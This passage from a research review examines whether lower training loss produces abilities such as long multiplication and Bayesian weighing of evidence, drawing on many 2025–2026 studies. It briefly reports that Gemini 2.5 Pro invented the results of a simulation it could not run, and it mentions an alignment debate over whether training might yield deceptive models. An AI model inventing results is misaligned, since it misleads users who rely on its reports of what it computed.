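So a model can greatly lower its loss on products without learning to multiply. If it learns two digits at each end of an eight-digit product, it saves 9.2 of the 18.4 nats and still gets almost every answer wrong. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small networks trained to multiply 40-digit numbers by a single digit. They learned the answer's digits from both ends inwards at the same time, whether the answer was written forwards, backwards or in either of two scrambled orders.

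### How well models multiply without written steps

Long multiplication lags when a model must answer straight away, without writing out any working. Models have improved quickly at this. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models on four-digit products, requiring an immediate answer after ten solved examples. Scores ranged from 31.5 to 99.3 percent, with four models above 90 percent. The scores are not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers accessed the models through outside providers and couldn't control how each one ran.

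Some language models can therefore multiply four-digit numbers in one go, but the success of modern assistants is still weak evidence for Steinhardt's rule.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured how accuracy falls as the amount of calculation grows. The paper calculated this amount, the "arithmetic load", by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of nonzero digits. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 8 × 2 = 16 for 4,000 × 6,000. Two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100, and above that level accuracy was often close to zero.

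The researchers presented the same problems as text, images and recorded speech to models from several companies. The models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, even where they multiplied badly, so their errors came mainly from the calculation.

Occasional slips could explain part of the fall in accuracy. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two six-digit numbers requires 36. If errors are independent slips on these single-digit products, a model that gets 95 percent of four-digit problems right should get about 89 percent of six-digit ones right, and a model that gets 31.5 percent of four-digit problems right should get about 7 percent. A model must therefore do well on shorter numbers before a score near zero on long ones suggests that its method has stopped working.

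### A solution that training misses

A model might fail at multiplication because its network is too small to do it, or because training doesn't find weights that can. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, distinguished between these explanations by training the same small two-layer network in different ways. The training set contained 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand of those possible.

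When the network trained only on questions and answers, it got about 81 percent of digits right but less than 1 percent of whole answers. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the eight digits, about 19 percent of whole answers would have been right. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, then the third-lowest, but never learned the four in between. Those four were the only remaining source of loss and produced nearly all of the gradient, yet their loss stopped falling. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

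Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer network on examples that included written working. With each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. By the end, the network got 100 percent of answers right without writing any steps, so two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

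Their other remedy didn't use written working at all. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for column $k$ is

$$t_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor\frac{t_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

and the digit is the remainder when $t_k$ is divided by 10. These are the totals in the table above: 42, 23, 87 and so on. The researchers added a second term to the loss, which rewarded the network for predicting $t_k$ as well as the digit. Accuracy rose to 99 percent.

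The two results are the clearest counterexample to a strong reading of Steinhardt's rule. The ability would lower the loss and the network has the capacity for it, but ordinary training still doesn't produce it. Training had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although a much better solution exists further away. Predicting the column totals presumably helped because it rewards partial progress. A network that includes three of the four products in a column gets closer to the right total, even if the digit is still wrong.

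However, the question in the paper's title is broader than its evidence. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95 percent accuracy after training on multiplication. Later work also shows that accuracy can depend heavily on how the numbers are written. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit products, with extra examples that involve many carries. The network trained on numbers written in the usual way got 1 percent right, while three networks trained with a space between the digits, differing only in their random seeds, got 89, 80 and 78 percent right.

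A space just before each digit of the answer gives the network an extra position, although the space itself contains no information about the numbers. Without the spaces, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network represented the carry at the spaces as an angle on a ring. When they replaced the internal state there with one from a problem with a different carry, the network often wrote the digit that the new carry would produce. In one middle column, it did so in up to 84 percent of cases.

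The remaining errors were nearly always off by one, as you would expect if the network got the carry slightly wrong. This looks much more like a real procedure for long multiplication than the bundles of rules in general language models. The researchers see no contradiction, because predicting ordinary text never required those models to track carries systematically. The comparison between formats is less secure than it looks, because they trained only one network without spaces. They also haven't tested whether the spaces help by separating two jobs or just by giving the network more room to calculate.

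Researchers also disagree about why the middle digits are hard. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that each middle digit depends on many digits far apart in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that this difficulty comes from writing the digits in a row. Wei arranged the products of single binary digits in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with just 321 parameters learned the steps from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

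This shows that long multiplication consists of simple steps, but not that a language model could discover them, because Wei supplied the products in the right arrangement and trained the network on every intermediate step. Ordinary text that gives only the finished product provides neither the arrangement nor the steps. The other kinds of network Wei tried, including the transformer design that language models use, also learned single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them many times.

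Both sides of this disagreement accept that ordinary networks can multiply numbers of a fixed length with the right training. Wei cites Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 percent by combining several changes, such as writing the answer backwards, adding layers and starting with shorter numbers.

### What written steps change

Most of the difficulty disappears if a model writes out its working. Satariyan and colleagues' network reached 100 percent accuracy after 13,000 training steps when it could write out its working, while the best network without written working reached only 89 percent after 100,000. A model reads its own earlier output, so it can calculate one column total, write it down and use it for the next column, instead of fitting the whole calculation into the few layers between reading the question and producing a digit.

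Each written step must still be small enough for the model to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote out the products of single digits correctly, with the right number of zeros, but scored 0 percent on multi-digit multiplication. The format required it to add as many as nine of these products in a single final step. The paper concludes that six layers are too few for such a sum. Too little practice with long sums could also explain the failure, but in either case the written steps did not break up the addition, which was the hard part.

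Steinhardt acknowledged that his rule about loss predicts written reasoning less clearly than it predicts arithmetic. A model lowers its loss by predicting the worked solutions in textbooks. But where a web page prints only 4,827 × 3,516 = 16,971,732, the model lowers its loss by producing the answer immediately. Most writers use a calculator and don't show any working, so a model that imitates them won't show any either.

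*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained networks on multiplication problems and varied the share of examples that included the working. When all of them did, the networks soon learned to multiply. When only 10 or 25 percent did, accuracy stayed near zero as long as the networks always chose the most probable next token, because this made them skip the working. When they chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs jumped to about the share of examples with working, because those networks could multiply whenever they happened to start writing out the steps.

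Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to as much as 100 percent. At least in the runs with the jump, pre-training had already taught the networks the steps, and reinforcement learning made the networks use them. Someone who looked only at the most probable answers would have concluded that the ability appeared only after pre-training.

Steinhardt used his second principle to explain written reasoning. Answering at once is the simpler heuristic, and it works better for small models, whose mistakes accumulate when they write a long solution. If a product takes 30 steps and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer depends heavily on the reliability of each step:

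| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that gets 10 percent of products right by answering immediately should not write out the steps if each step is only 90 percent reliable, but it should if each is 99 percent reliable. The better method can therefore change quite suddenly while the reliability of single steps improves steadily. Lower loss made the steps reliable, but it didn't make the models write them out. People did that by asking for written reasoning, as Steinhardt noted.

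This gap in the rule has become more important since he wrote. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written-out reasoning rather than from more reasoning before each token. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, measured how long people take to do the tasks that models can do without written reasoning. This time has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning, where it doubled every 182 days. The two studies used different kinds of task, so written reasoning may not explain all of the difference. Even so, the argument from training loss applies most directly to what a model can do before it writes the next token, and progress there has been slower.

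### When the rule fails

Multiplication suggests several reasons why an ability that would lower the loss may not appear. One is that the network has too few layers. Each layer can use the results of the layer before, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out before it produces a token. This limit, which Steinhardt mentioned in a footnote, is most obvious for tasks such as predicting the output of a program that repeats a calculation thousands of times, where each round depends on the last.

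Multiplication is a less clear case. Long multiplication takes more steps as the numbers grow, but many of them can happen in parallel, so a wide enough network could do many of them in a few layers. Two layers were enough for four-digit numbers.

A more general obstacle is that there is no gradual path to the solution. The odd-or-even puzzles that Michaud and colleagues invented are a pure example. Knowing two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and networks did eventually learn these puzzles. But there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20, so without any reward for partial success, a network would have almost no chance of finding the right ones.

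Weighing evidence is easier to learn gradually, because each clue the model weighs in the detective novel lowers the expected loss by itself, as each step of a sum does. If multiplication lags because it lacks such a gradual path, evidence-weighing should resemble addition more than multiplication, at least when the clues are independent.

A model may also have easier ways to lower the loss. Predicting the two digits at each end of a product gives half the possible reduction, and a model can learn to do this without computing the column totals. In ordinary text, it may be able to copy the product from an earlier paragraph or remember it from another page. Each of these shortcuts leaves less to gain from multiplying properly. Learning to multiply would still lower the loss, but at any point in training there may be thousands of other ways to lower it by the same amount.

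Finally, the loss may stop falling before the ability becomes worth learning. Developers could run short of new text or computing power, for example. Steinhardt also noted in the footnote that the loss might level off above zero.

Inverting a cryptographic hash is the extreme case. A hash function turns any text, such as a password, into a string of seemingly random characters. Calculating the string from the password is easy, but the designers made recovering the password from the string as hard as possible. Lists of hashes with their passwords exist on the internet, and some have probably ended up in training data. A model that could invert the hash would lower its loss on a password of eight random lowercase letters by 26 nats, a larger reduction than on the four-digit product.

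The ability therefore meets the conditions of Steinhardt's rule, since it would lower the loss and no current model has it, but nobody expects it to emerge. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and a good hash function gives completely different strings for two passwords that differ by one letter, so a nearly correct guess gives no hint of how to improve it. It is easier for the model to memorise the hashes of popular passwords such as "123456". Few abilities are this hard to learn, but the example shows that the rule should also require training to have some practical way of reaching the ability.

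### Does training select for lower loss?

AI alignment researchers have argued over how to state that condition. Their dispute began with whether training might produce models that deceive people, but it applies to any prediction that a model will learn something because it would lower the loss. People who make such predictions often say that training "selects for" whatever lowers the loss.

Critics of the phrase "selects for" object that training starts from one set of weights and repeatedly makes a small change that reduces the loss on the current batch of text, rather than comparing all possible networks and choosing the best. These small changes may not lead to a particular algorithm, even if it would achieve a lower loss. The critics also see no reason to assume that future models must reach a loss so low that only one particular ability could explain it. They ask what the phrase predicts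 beyond the loss tending to fall.

Defenders reply that training obviously puts strong pressure on models towards a low loss, because that is its purpose. They don't claim that the model aims for a low loss or knows anything about its training. In the more careful version of their argument, they assume that future models will reach a certain level of performance, then ask which algorithm that reaches this level is easiest for training to find. The critics find this version more reasonable but say that people who reason from loss rarely use it.

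The multiplication experiments support the critics' central point. An algorithm with lower loss existed and fitted into two layers, but Bai and colleagues' network didn't learn it from training on questions and answers. One participant in the dispute concluded more broadly that if a model can't learn to multiply long numbers in one go, even though this would directly help it predict text, it is unlikely to learn complicated reasoning that helps less directly.

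Multiplication needs an unusual number of exact steps in sequence. Another participant argued that weighing evidence might take only a few steps, and that large networks can do a great deal in parallel. So failing at multiplication is strong evidence about tasks with long chains of exact steps, but much weaker evidence about judging a witness or guessing what a character will do next.

Satariyan and colleagues raised accuracy from 1 percent to 89 percent by putting spaces between the digits. The simple appeal to loss doesn't explain this improvement, because a network that multiplied perfectly would have no loss on the answer with or without the spaces. The defenders' careful version does explain it, because the spaces made that solution easier for training to find.

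## Do today's models follow the evidence they are given?

Gopher scored well on FEVER, but a model can do that partly by noticing that a sentence is about the wrong subject, or by remembering the answer. To test whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence, researchers change the evidence and check whether the verdict changes too. They have also given models evidence that contradicts what they already believe, shown them documents that disagree with each other, and compared how they update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Most of these tests use assistants, whose later training may have changed how they treat evidence, so the few results from base models matter most for Steinhardt's rule.

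### Removing or swapping the evidence

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a claim and cite the sentences that justified their verdict. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained further to follow instructions, often kept its verdict instead. For example, after the deletion of the sentence supporting the FEVER claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a model might still call the claim supported and cite an unrelated sentence.

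The researchers measured the effect of the first deletion as

$$1-\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the model's accuracy with all the evidence and $a_1$ is its accuracy after the deletion, judged against the same labels. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, the model scores 0.33. Complete reliance on the evidence would score 1. In practice accuracy levelled off well above zero, and Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence in front of them.

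That conclusion may be too strong. If a model cites the wrong sentence, deleting that sentence leaves the real evidence in place. FEVER's annotators also marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could, so the remaining text may still support a claim after a deletion. And a model that remembers facts about Queen has good reason to call the claim true even without the page. Predicting text well requires combining memory with evidence, and pre-training includes nothing like an instruction to ignore everything outside the page.

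Swapping the evidence is more informative, because the new text goes with a different verdict. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, did this with GPT-2, which is tiny and old by current standards. (They give its size, 124 million parameters, only for another experiment in the same paper.) They fine-tuned it on 50,000 FEVER examples and added a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and predicts the verdict. Then they kept each claim and replaced its evidence:

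| What the classifier reads | Accuracy before the swap | Follows the new evidence | Keeps the original verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence | 44% | 46% | 23% |
| The whole text | 84% | 34% | 45% |

In the remaining cases the classifier chose the third label. The modest apparent success in the first row probably doesn't come from weighing evidence. The evidence seems to come before the claim in the text, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activity on the evidence can't contain any information about the claim. A classifier given only that activity therefore can't compare the two. The second row is the fairer test because the classifier could make that comparison, and there it gave the original verdict more often than the one the new evidence supported. It had evidently learned to rely partly on the wording of the claim.

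Both rows describe the added classifier. GPT-2's own written verdicts were right on about 80 percent of ordinary examples, but that figure doesn't measure how the verdicts would have changed after a swap.

Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a four-layer network from scratch, and its results were suspiciously good. With the whole text visible, its classifier was 99 percent accurate, and when only the evidence was changed, its verdict matched the new evidence 98 percent of the time. They attribute the accuracy to a correlation between claims and labels, but a classifier that relied on the claim would have kept its original verdict. Some information about the correct label may have leaked to the classifier.

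### When the evidence contradicts a stored belief

A model is sometimes right to keep believing a claim after reading evidence against it. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure of a claim, then reads that it is false in a source that is right 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, so the model should still be 83 percent sure. If it had started only 60 percent sure, the same evidence should bring it down to 27 percent.

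The best-known early experiment tested the simpler question of whether a model will follow a prompt that contradicts associations it learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes few-shot prompts with flipped labels, such as film reviews where every enthusiastic one is labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". A model that follows the prompt should label the next enthusiastic review "negative". Small models still used the labels in their ordinary sense, but large models could follow the flipped labels, even though they had presumably learned the ordinary associations more strongly.

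The experiment covered base models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, so it supports the rule more directly than most experiments do. A model that adapts to a document's odd conventions will predict the rest of the document better. But adopting a labeling convention is very different from deciding whether a document is credible, and in this experiment resisting a flipped label is never the right response.

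Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested resistance as well. They first asked seven models for verdicts without any evidence, several times over, and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. Where a model was right, they showed it false evidence, which they had made with GPT-4o by replacing key names in the real evidence or rewriting it to say the opposite. Where a model was wrong, they showed it the real evidence. For claims on which the models were confident:

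| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% |

A model that believed every document would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second, and a model that ignored documents would do the reverse. All seven models fell between these extremes. A model's accuracy without evidence reveals little about how it responds to evidence. Qwen3-32B was right on 88 percent of claims without evidence, the most of any model, but on only 45 percent when given false evidence.

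Only DeepSeek-v3 changed its verdict clearly more often for true evidence than for false. Llama3-8B gave up 70 percent of its right verdicts when shown false evidence and corrected only 31 percent of its wrong ones when shown true evidence. These results don't show that models prefer falsehoods, because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original, whereas real fact-checks often reach their conclusions indirectly. The claims that a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

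The models behaved as Bayes' rule requires in one respect. All seven corrected wrong verdicts more often when they had initially been unsure. DeepSeek-v3, for example, corrected 67 percent of its wrong verdicts when it had been unsure and 41 percent when it had been confident. Five of the seven also kept correct verdicts more often when they were confident in them.

Another part of the test used news from 2024 and 2025 that the models couldn't have read about in training. After seeing a supporting document, Llama3-8B accepted 95 percent of the claims it had confidently rejected, and Gemini-2.5-flash accepted 29 percent. But all 3,995 claims were true, so Llama could have scored this high just by answering "supported" whenever it saw a relevant document.

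Sun and colleagues also compared Llama 3 models of four sizes, using a combined score that is positive when true evidence corrects a model more readily than false evidence misleads it. The score was negative at 1 and 3 billion parameters and reached 0.50 at 70 billion. This fits the flipped-label result. However, all the models here seem to have had further training, and none of the seven in the main test is a leading model of 2026.

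Models' stated confidence may respond to evidence even less than their verdicts do. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models became very confident when the evidence was purely helpful. Conflicting evidence tended to lower their confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant.

### What later training changes

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model on examples of requests and good responses, can make it less likely to follow the evidence in its prompt. In the flipped-label experiments, instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn from the prompt, but it increased their reliance on prior expectations even more. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction-tuned models couldn't follow flipped labels on any of the datasets tested. The researchers then trained models on prompts that used arbitrary symbols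 as labels, so the models couldn't rely on the labels' ordinary meanings. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although none of the training examples had them.

A likely reason for the loss is that few training examples depend on text supplied by the user. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found this in three instruction datasets. A model trained on such data can learn to give the user's text less weight. When the researchers added a special token to the examples that did depend on the user's text, models learned to pay more attention to that text whenever the token appeared.

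How much a model relies on the evidence also depends on the answers it is trained to give. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that training a model on questions whose answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory, while training it on passages that contradict its memory makes it rely less. Deng and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the evidence and its usual verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer. On four datasets, these models depended more on the evidence than models given ordinary fine-tuning.

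Developers can therefore weaken or strengthen a model's use of evidence after pre-training, sometimes without meaning to, so an assistant's behavior is not a good guide to what lower pre-training loss produces. An assistant that keeps its original answer despite contrary evidence may have started as a base model that didn't, and one that follows documents closely may have learned to do so from examples like Deng and colleagues'.

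### Documents that disagree

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes a way to measure which kinds of text a model favors when two documents conflict. The researchers searched the web for pages giving opposite answers to 238 questions and collected 2,208 paragraphs, averaging about 365 words each. They kept a paragraph only if the model being tested, in one case the assistant version of Llama 2, gave that paragraph's answer after reading it alone. Then they showed the model pairs of paragraphs that disagreed. Because the model had already understood each paragraph, its choice between them should reflect which one it found more convincing. However, the design can't show which paragraph should have been more convincing.

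*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) isolates one possible influence on a model's verdict, the reliability of the source. Each piece of evidence came with a label rating its source, and the researchers changed only these labels, not the texts or source names. They tested small Qwen models (3 to 8 billion parameters), including some trained to fact-check with reinforcement learning. In one example, about social distancing at a funeral, raising one source's rating reversed the verdict. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the label change can have caused the reversal.

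The researchers treat every such reversal as an error. They think a label may change a model's confidence or prompt it to search for more evidence, but should not change its verdict. Under Bayes' rule, however, a label can justify a different verdict. Suppose a page from a source that is right 80 percent of the time calls a claim true, and a page from a source that is right 60 percent of the time calls it false. If the two are independent and nothing else favours either side, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that the claim is true. If the second source turns out to be right 90 percent of the time, the odds become 2.25 to 1 that the claim is false, so the verdict should change even though the text of both pages is the same.

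A reversal is a mistake only if it is out of proportion to the change in reliability, and judging that takes a numerical standard.

### Base models and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which gave the odds in the detective novel, has this form for two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $x$:

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) points out that all of these quantities can be read from a base model, because each is the probability of some continuation. In one of its examples, a conversation about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and the candidates are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

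Suppose the model first assigns Shakespeare four times the probability of Austen. It also assigns the remark six times the probability when the speaker has just named Austen as when the speaker has just named Shakespeare. After the remark, the odds on Austen should rise from 1:4 to 6:4. If the model instead assigns the two equal probability, its odds on Austen have risen fourfold instead of sixfold, which is $\ln 4/\ln 6$, or 77 percent, of the correct change on a logarithmic scale.

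Imran and colleagues made 6,460 comparisons of this kind in ten subject areas. They calculated the correlation between the changes Bayes' rule required and the changes the models made, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The slope of that relationship shows how large the models' changes were relative to the required ones, and the correct slope is also 1.

| Base model | Parameters | Correlation | Slope | Moved in the right direction |
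|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

This is probably the best evidence so far that judging evidence improves with pre-training. The models had only been pre-trained, and the test only requires them to continue text. Across five model families, the correlation rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of a jump. The smallest Llama 3 model nearly matched a Pythia model ten times its size, presumably because it had trained on far more text. We would expect this if loss matters more than size.

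The models still fell well short of Bayes' rule. Even the best model changed its probabilities less than half as much as it should have, and a quarter of its changes were in the wrong direction. Imran and colleagues don't know why the changes were too small, but they suspect it has to do with the evidence being much less probable, as a string of words, than the names. When they followed Pythia models through training, the correlation tended to rise, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the link with falling loss within a single run remains unproven. The largest model they tested had only 15 billion parameters.

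The test also checks only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A model that treated a love of social observers as a sign of favouring Shakespeare would get full marks if it changed its odds to match. Using a different measure, Fluri and colleagues had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues attribute this to a scoring method that may penalise more confident models.

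*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that in 2024 Falck and colleagues found language models violating a different requirement of Bayes' rule. If someone who reasons by this rule thinks the next toss of a coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads, imagining further tosses at those odds shouldn't, on average, change that estimate. In controlled tests of this kind, the models' estimates drifted.

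### Assistants with and without written reasoning

Recent assistants can apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly if they have room to work through the calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight proteins and six laboratory experiments. The prompt gave the initial probability of each protein and the exact chances of every experimental result. The model chose experiments, saw the results and stated new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the correct ones.

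All five models tested, including versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, did badly when they had to answer immediately. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian calculation would have given. The newer models often picked out the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability. With written reasoning switched on, the three models that offered it came very close to the right probabilities, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters matched the Bayesian calculation throughout. The few errors were arithmetic slips.

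A harder version could not be solved exactly by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this and the need for a simulation, but then made up the simulation's results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its answer again matched the Bayesian calculation.

The protein test requires more calculation than judgement, because the prompt already gives the strength of every piece of evidence. It resembles long multiplication in this way, and writing out the steps turned failure into success in both. A juror, by contrast, has to decide how much a nervous witness's testimony is worth before combining it with other evidence. The researchers' other test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, is a little closer to the juror's task. The models had to judge for themselves how well an answer such as "yes, it swims" fitted each animal, and the researchers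 checked whether the models' overall probabilities agreed with those separate judgements. Written reasoning helped again, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

The consistency of models' forecasts also depended on having related questions in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities for sets of related future events and looked for contradictions, such as giving 60 percent to one outcome and 50 percent to the only alternative. Someone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.10 for a guaranteed return of 1. When each question came in a separate chat, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for nearly every model and type of question. When the questions came in one chat, Gemma 4 contradicted itself in only one of 30 sets.

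A model may also have a better internal estimate than the one it states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies Imran and colleagues' measure to models playing strategic games. In the early rounds, changes in the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal activity were much closer to Bayes' rule than changes in the beliefs the models stated.

### Learning from what actually happened

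Ordinary text records what happened, but rarely how confident a careful observer should have been beforehand. Qiu and colleagues tested whether outcomes alone are enough to teach a model Bayesian reasoning. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, then sees which flight the user wanted. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule. The program's recommendations were sometimes wrong, especially in the early rounds.

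Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined these models in detail, mainly versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the Bayesian program about a third of the time, no better than chance. They call this starting model pre-trained, but it may already have been instruction-tuned. Training on true choices raised the agreement to 69 percent, and training on the program's recommendations raised it to 84 percent. The order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires.

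The comparison is biased toward the second version, because the researchers scored both versions by their agreement with the program that the second had learned from. But the second version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and the last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the version that learned from true choices.

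The researchers then used probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity. The version trained on true choices had less accurate estimates and didn't make full use of them, since the Bayesian program made better recommendations from the same estimates. Replacing its estimates with the better model's improved its recommendations, but not to the better model's level.

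In theory, training on true choices should be enough, because a model minimises its expected loss on them by giving each flight the probability that Bayes' rule assigns. The same argument predicts that evidence-weighing will emerge from pre-training. But true choices are noisy. In the first round the model has no information about the user, so the right answer looks almost random, whereas the program's recommendation always follows from the evidence so far. Learning the rule from outcomes should therefore take many more examples. Pre-training provides far more text than this fine-tuning did, but passages that call for weighing evidence are sparse in it and differ from one another.
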